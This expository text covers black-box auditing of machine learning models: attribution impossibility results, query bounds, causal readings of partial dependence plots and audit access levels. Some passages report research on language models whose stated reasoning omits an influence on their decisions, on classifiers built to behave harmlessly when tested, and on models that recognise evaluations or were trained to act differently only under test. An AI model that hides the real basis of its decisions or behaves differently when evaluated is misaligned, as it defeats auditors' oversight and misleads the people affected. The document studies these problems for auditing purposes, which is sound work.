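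The test used with planted hints also works with attributes that occur in real applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose attributes that might matter in hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and then rewrite the applications to add or remove each one. Another model checked the rewrites and eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes because the texts differed in other ways too. The researchers reported an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly and was cited in the reasoning of at most 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

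In a test on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the text gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one version on the grounds of the applicant's debt relative to income and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt.

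To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor or disfavor certain attributes, and either to state this preference in its reasoning or to hide it. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

Paired inputs can therefore reveal an influence that a model's own explanation omits, but an omission doesn't make the explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short explanation has to leave things out. They had models answer the same hinted questions many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, though below 50% for two others. Repeated attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data tags. They also took explanations that did not mention the hint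 and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so those explanations had influenced the answers.

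## Judging what the results show about the model's reasoning

When an analyst raises every patient's glucose from low to high in Model A, the average score rises from 0.25 to 0.65. People draw four kinds of conclusion from such a result:

1. The average score rose in these queries.
2. Raising glucose raises the score for patients in general.
3. The model adds a fixed amount to the score when glucose is high.
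4. High glucose raises a person's risk of diabetes.

Each conclusion needs evidence that the ones above it don't. The conclusion about the queries themselves needs only a record of them that includes the model's version, its settings and any processing of the inputs. If the model can give different answers to the same input, as many language models can, the analyst also has to repeat the queries.

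### From the queries to other inputs

A classifier with 30 yes/no features has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible inputs. Changing one feature at a time in each of 1,000 recorded cases reaches at most 30,000 of them, about one in 36,000. Changing features in pairs reaches up to 435,000 more. Both methods would miss behavior that appears only when three particular features change together.

An analyst who tests cases chosen at random from a stated population can draw conclusions about the untested cases without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the analyst raises the glucose value in 3,000 randomly chosen patients' records and no score falls. The analyst can then be 95% confident that the score would fall for less than about 0.1% of that population, which could still mean up to about 100 people a year in a hospital that sees 100,000 patients annually.

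A conclusion about every possible input requires an assumption about the model. Assuming additivity saves the most queries. If the model is additive, 31 queries determine the score for all 1.07 billion inputs: one with no features present and one for each feature on its own. If pairs of features can interact but larger groups can't, the analyst needs 466 queries.

Monotonicity means that adding a feature never lowers the score, but it doesn't determine how much the score changes. If a patient with ten of the 30 features gets the label "at risk", so does everyone who has those ten and any of the others. That one query therefore determines the label for all 1,048,576 combinations of features that include those ten.

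For continuous features, the usual assumption is smoothness, a limit on how fast the score can change. If the slope never exceeds L, a bump of height ε in the curve must be about 2ε/L wide. A random query in a range of width δ therefore hits the bump with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that n queries can detect such a change with probability

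1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose the glucose range is 100 units wide, the bump is 0.1 high, and the score never changes by more than 0.02 per unit. The bump is then about 10 units wide, and 22 random queries find it 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For an example with ten pixels of an image, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give an over 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The assumption that the score changes gradually fails for models whose scores jump at thresholds, such as decision trees and Models A, B and C.

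Queries can refute these assumptions but rarely prove them. A single patient whose score falls when glucose rises disproves monotonicity, but even thousands of patients whose scores rise would not prove it. The best evidence is a guarantee from the way the developer built the model, for example as a sum of separate curves. Such knowledge also affects how many queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study of auditing with explanations, shows that this number varies greatly with the class of models the auditor considers possible and the kind of explanation the developer provides. The worst-case results are discouraging, but explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries in the experiments.

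All of these calculations also assume that the model treats a test like any other input. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the system can recognize a test and respond differently. A dishonest developer could build a classifier that responds harmlessly to inputs unlike real data and applies its real rule to ordinary cases, and a partial dependence curve might then show mostly the harmless responses. Language models may recognize tests without being designed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 language models could all tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89. This ability doesn't show that a model acts differently when it recognizes a test,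 but auditors should still make test inputs as realistic as possible.

### Why attribution scores can't replace queries

Attribution methods such as SHAP summarize a model's behavior on a given case as one number per feature. People often use these numbers to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. They prove that such inferences can be no better than random guessing.

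Their main theorem covers attribution methods that have both of these properties:

- **Completeness.** The numbers for a case add up to the difference between its score and the average score over a baseline, which is a reference set of one or more cases.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model.

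SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline case to the case being explained.

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the feature's attribution, which is the patient's score minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose glucose is the only feature, a patient scores 0.5 and the baseline average is 0.2. Glucose then gets 0.3, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at this patient's glucose level.

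The proof extends this idea to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the model unchanged near the case and alter it further away to give the attribution whatever value they choose. This requires continuous features, a baseline with some values outside the neighborhood of the case, and a type of model flexible enough to represent piecewise linear functions. Most neural networks meet the last condition. Linear models don't meet it, and attributions correctly recover their behavior.

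A user might look at an attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with the feature. For any decision rule, the guaranteed success rate for rising models and the guaranteed success rate for falling models add up to at most 100%, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

These guarantees concern the worst model of each kind, and trained models might be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

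The theorem does not directly cover partial dependence, which produces a curve of average scores instead of one number per feature for a case. The heights of its curves are also not complete. For an invented patient with high glucose and low BMI in Model B, the glucose curve is 0.175 above its average and the BMI curve is 0.175 below its average. These differences add up to zero, but the patient's score is 0.35 below the average score.

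Partial dependence is still not a safe guide to individual cases, since a flat average can hide scores that rise for some patients and fall for others. An ICE curve is more direct because each of its points is a query about the patient in question, so no inference is needed at those points. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise deciding exactly what the question is, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

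Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach similar conclusions about a wider range of methods. They represent what a user already knows about the model as a set of possible models. The prediction for one case rules out some of them. An explanation is informative if it narrows the remaining models to a less complex set, where a set's complexity is how well its models can fit random labels.

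If an analyst knows that the model is linear, the gradient at one point and the prediction there determine the whole model. If the model may also contain tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient is no longer informative, because it may describe only a wiggle. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. The same is true of the rules that Anchors builds for individual cases. Counterfactual explanations, which give a changed version of the case with a different label, become informative if the analyst knows a limit on the model's slope. By the same reasoning, an analyst who finds a set of medications that decides one patient's label can infer little about similar patients without knowing more about the model.

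The researchers suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable their models are, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around a case. They doubt that current local explanations are appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation. Recipients may also be unable to check the explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who can collect decisions and explanations from a provider and look for inconsistencies. When there are many features, these auditors may need an unreasonably large number of queries to find out whether the provider invented the explanations.

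Attribution can have problems even when the model is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning one number to each feature can't represent some extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes assigning numbers to groups of features instead.

### Identical outputs, different workings

Even a complete list of inputs and outputs would not show how a model works. Here are two programs that both implement Model B.

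- Program 1 counts how many of the patient's two values are high. If the count is two, it returns 0.8. Otherwise it returns 0.1.
- Program 2 contains a table with the four combinations of high and low values and a score for each. It finds the patient's combination and returns the score next to it.

The programs give the same output for every possible patient, so no set of queries can tell them apart. Someone with access to the code can tell them apart immediately, or can test them by changing an internal value. Program 1 keeps a count, which Program 2 doesn't have, and if an analyst sets that count to two for a patient with low values, the score jumps to 0.8.

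Queries can still rule out many ways a model might work. Model B can't work by adding a fixed amount for high glucose, because raising glucose changes the score only when BMI is high. If changing only glucose changes the score, the model must use glucose somehow. But a surrogate's rules may look nothing like the model's own calculation even at perfect fidelity, and a language model's stated reasons can omit an influence that paired inputs reveal.

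Some research on explanations ignores this gap. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) identifies an assumption behind some tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the model. The assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Such a test would reject a method that correctly described one of the two programs as counting and the other as looking up answers in a table.

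*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on models that answer questions about images, points out that two processes can give similar weight to the same inputs and still perform completely different operations. Similar weights are therefore necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

### When the outputs are all that matters

The difference between the two programs does not matter for many purposes. A regulator may want to know whether applicants who differ only in their names get different answers. A hospital may want to know which patients a model is likely to misclassify. A rejected borrower may want to know which changes would lead to approval, which researchers call recourse. The answers to these questions are the same for any two programs that agree on every input, so neither program is preferable on grounds of fairness or accuracy.

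This reply is convincing if someone knows the output for every relevant input. Usually nobody does, and knowing the process can then fill the gaps. For example, a person who has read Program 1 can predict its output for any patient without running it.

The process also matters to anyone who plans to change the model. Lowering the required count in Program 1 from two to one would give a score of 0.8 to every patient with exactly one high value. Changing one entry in Program 2's table would affect only patients with that entry's combination of values.

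Recourse requires some knowledge of cause and effect as well as the input-output function, because changing one feature may also change others. A patient who loses weight may also have lower glucose afterwards, so a query that changes only BMI could give the wrong answer about the patient's next score.

### When a curve describes the world

A model can predict well without showing what would happen if somebody intervened. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who estimates from students' grades how many hours they studied. The estimates may be good, but giving a student a few extra points won't increase the hours that student studied.

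Zhao and Hastie point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Let m(v, X) be the average outcome among people with glucose v and other features X. Under certain conditions, the average outcome if everyone's glucose were set to v is

E( m(v, X) )

If we replace the true average outcome m with the model's score f, we get the definition of partial dependence. If f is close to m and the conditions hold, the curve estimates the causal effect of glucose.

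The conditions concern a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects.

1. **None of the other features is an effect of the feature under study.** Suppose high BMI raises glucose, which raises the risk of diabetes. The partial dependence curve for BMI holds glucose fixed, so it leaves out the risk that BMI adds by raising glucose. The curve for glucose doesn't have this problem, because in this diagram BMI is a cause of glucose.
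2. **The other features block every back-door path.** A back-door path connects the feature to the outcome through something that influences the feature. If age raises both glucose and the risk of diabetes, it creates such a path, and including age in the model blocks it. An unrecorded common cause leaves its path open.

Adding more features can make the results misleading. Suppose a poor diet raises both glucose and the number of clinic visits, while a family history of diabetes raises both the number of visits and the risk of diabetes. Among patients with the same number of visits, those with a good diet are more likely to have a family history of diabetes, because their visits are less likely to be due to diet. Including clinic visits but neither diet nor family history therefore creates a misleading association between glucose and diabetes.

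The adjustment also requires data on people at each glucose level for every combination of the other features. The four hospital records lack the mixed combinations, so we can't tell from them whether the true effect of high glucose is 0.40 (as Model A's curve suggests), 0.35 (Model B's), 0 (Model C's) or some other value.

Zhao and Hastie illustrate the method with house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't affect any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms. The curves suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. They leave open whether pollution causes the drop or an unmeasured factor causes both.

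Distance from the city's employment centers violates the condition that the features held fixed must not be effects of the one being varied, because location can influence crime and other features. In the raw data, homes farther from the centers cost more. With the other features fixed, the ICE curves show predicted price falling as distance grows, mainly for homes very close to a center. Both results can be right. Buyers may pay extra for a short commute but still pay less overall for homes near a center because of the problems that come with the location.

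A second example, with 398 car models, shows why good predictions are not enough. Acceleration was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but its partial dependence curves were much flatter than the trend in the raw data. The direction of the effect also differed among three learning algorithms.

Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires a good predictive model, knowledge of the causal structure, and suitable plots. They stress that the plots should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Knowledge of the causal structure is the hardest requirement to meet because, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes, observational data alone can neither confirm nor refute the back-door condition. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) presents a more cautious method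 that allows for unmeasured common causes and sorts features into causes, possible causes and non-causes of the model's output. The method does not identify causes of the disease or other outcome being predicted.

### Including effects on other features

*Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, extends partial dependence to account for how changing one feature affects others. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features. For each row and each grid value, the program sets the feature to that value, simulates the resulting changes in the features it influences, and runs the classifier on the altered row. The total dependence curve plots the average score at each grid value.

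In Model A, raising BMI while holding glucose fixed adds 0.3 to the score and never changes a label. If high BMI always led to high glucose, raising BMI from low to high would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.8 and change every patient's label from "not at risk" to "at risk". An auditor who saw only the partial dependence curve would then greatly underestimate how much the result depends on BMI.

Loftus and colleagues show that the direction can change too. In their simulation, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's salary S:

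F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

If funding stays the same, raising P from 0 to 1 lowers S by 1. If funding responds, funding rises by 2 and S rises by 1. The researchers found a similar reversal in real measurements of proteins in human cells. As the level of one protein increased, the predicted level of another rose in the total dependence curve but fell overall in the partial dependence curve, the ALE curve and the SHAP plot.

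They also prove that if the program resets all the other features to their recorded values, the result is identical to a partial dependence plot with ICE curves. Partial dependence can therefore always be read causally, as the direct effect of a feature on the model's output, whether or not the back-door conditions hold. This reading applies only to the model's output. In the salary simulation, a random forest's direct curve for income rose, although the true direct effect was negative.

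The method is useful for fairness audits because discrimination can operate through other features. A regulator can study an attribute that the classifier doesn't receive if the causal model describes how that attribute influences the inputs. Loftus and colleagues warn that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading plot. If several causal models are plausible, the analyst can compute a curve for each and show the range.

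### Why good predictions and a faithful explanation are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect description of a perfectly accurate model would not also describe the world. A reliability test compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. Neither test compares the model's structure with the structure of the world.

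Neural networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays predicted well on held-out images, but they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped to identify the source. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

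Testing at other hospitals exposed this shortcut, but it wouldn't expose one that works everywhere. If sick patients always lay differently on the table, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position would make the same predictions at every hospital. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could create such a case by altering an image, or find a ward that places every patient in the same position. Both approaches require prior knowledge about the disease or the hospital.

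A model could be right about every possible input and still reach its answers differently from nature, just as two programs with identical outputs can work differently. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, if outside evidence supports them, but can't by itself establish how the world works. Their argument is compatible with the back-door result because the causal diagram is outside evidence. The argument also applies to detailed studies of a network's internal circuits, which describe the network better but don't settle how the world works.

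### Would an interpretable model be better?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, where a few errors do little damage. It says that most people never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

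An interpretable model is clearly better for drawing conclusions about the process, because the reader has the actual calculation. The reader can also settle questions about untested inputs, since a short formula applies to all of them. Günther and colleagues further support this argument with their conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple. If they are right, explanations of single cases work least well for complex models, where they are most needed.

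However, an outside auditor can't choose the model, the loss of accuracy varies between datasets, and a reader can overlook the consequences of even a short formula.

A readable model can also mislead people about the world, as the rule about asthma and pneumonia did. People could find the rule because the model was readable, which strongly supports Rudin's argument, but to explain it they had to know how hospitals treated asthma patients. Rudin's argument is most persuasive when a team is still choosing a model for a high-stakes decision and has found an interpretable one that is about as accurate as the alternatives.

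### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more effectively, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see how its behavior changes. They also want auditors to have outside information such as the model's training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results.

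These kinds of access help with different conclusions. An auditor who can see a neural network's gradients can follow them toward inputs that cause a failure, which is often much faster than trying inputs at random. Changing the network's internal activity can test whether it uses a proposed process, as changing the count does in Program 1. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a language model that researchers trained to add certain notes to its code only when it was being tested. When they steered its internal activity toward the pattern associated with real use, it added the notes less often. Training data and documentation can show how records were produced, for example that someone filled in a value.

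*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* regards black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, but it does not settle when an audit needs more.

The two positions are easier to reconcile once the auditor specifies what the audit should establish. An auditor can estimate how often a hiring system gives different answers to applicants who differ only in their names by querying it on a suitable random sample. The auditor will usually need to look inside the system to show that no harmful exception exists, or that the system ignores a certain attribute for every possible applicant. White-box access doesn't guarantee an answer, because some questions about large tree ensembles are computationally intractable even when the auditor can see every tree.

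The table shows what evidence would be sufficient for each conclusion about glucose.

| Conclusion | Sufficient evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average score rose in these queries | A record of the inputs, outputs, model version and settings, with repeated queries if the outputs vary | Black-box |
| Raising glucose raises the score for most patients in a stated population | Queries on a random sample of that population, with a confidence interval, and no sign that the model treats tests differently | Black-box |
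| Raising glucose raises the score for every possible patient | Queries on every input, or a guaranteed property such as additivity and enough queries to determine the effect | Usually white-box, or a guarantee from the developer |
| The model adds a fixed amount for high glucose | The calculation itself, or changes to the model's internal parts that have the effects this process predicts | White-box |
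| High glucose raises a person's risk of diabetes | A randomized experiment, or an observational study with a well-supported causal diagram, the back-door conditions and data on all relevant combinations | Data on real outcomes, with or without the model |
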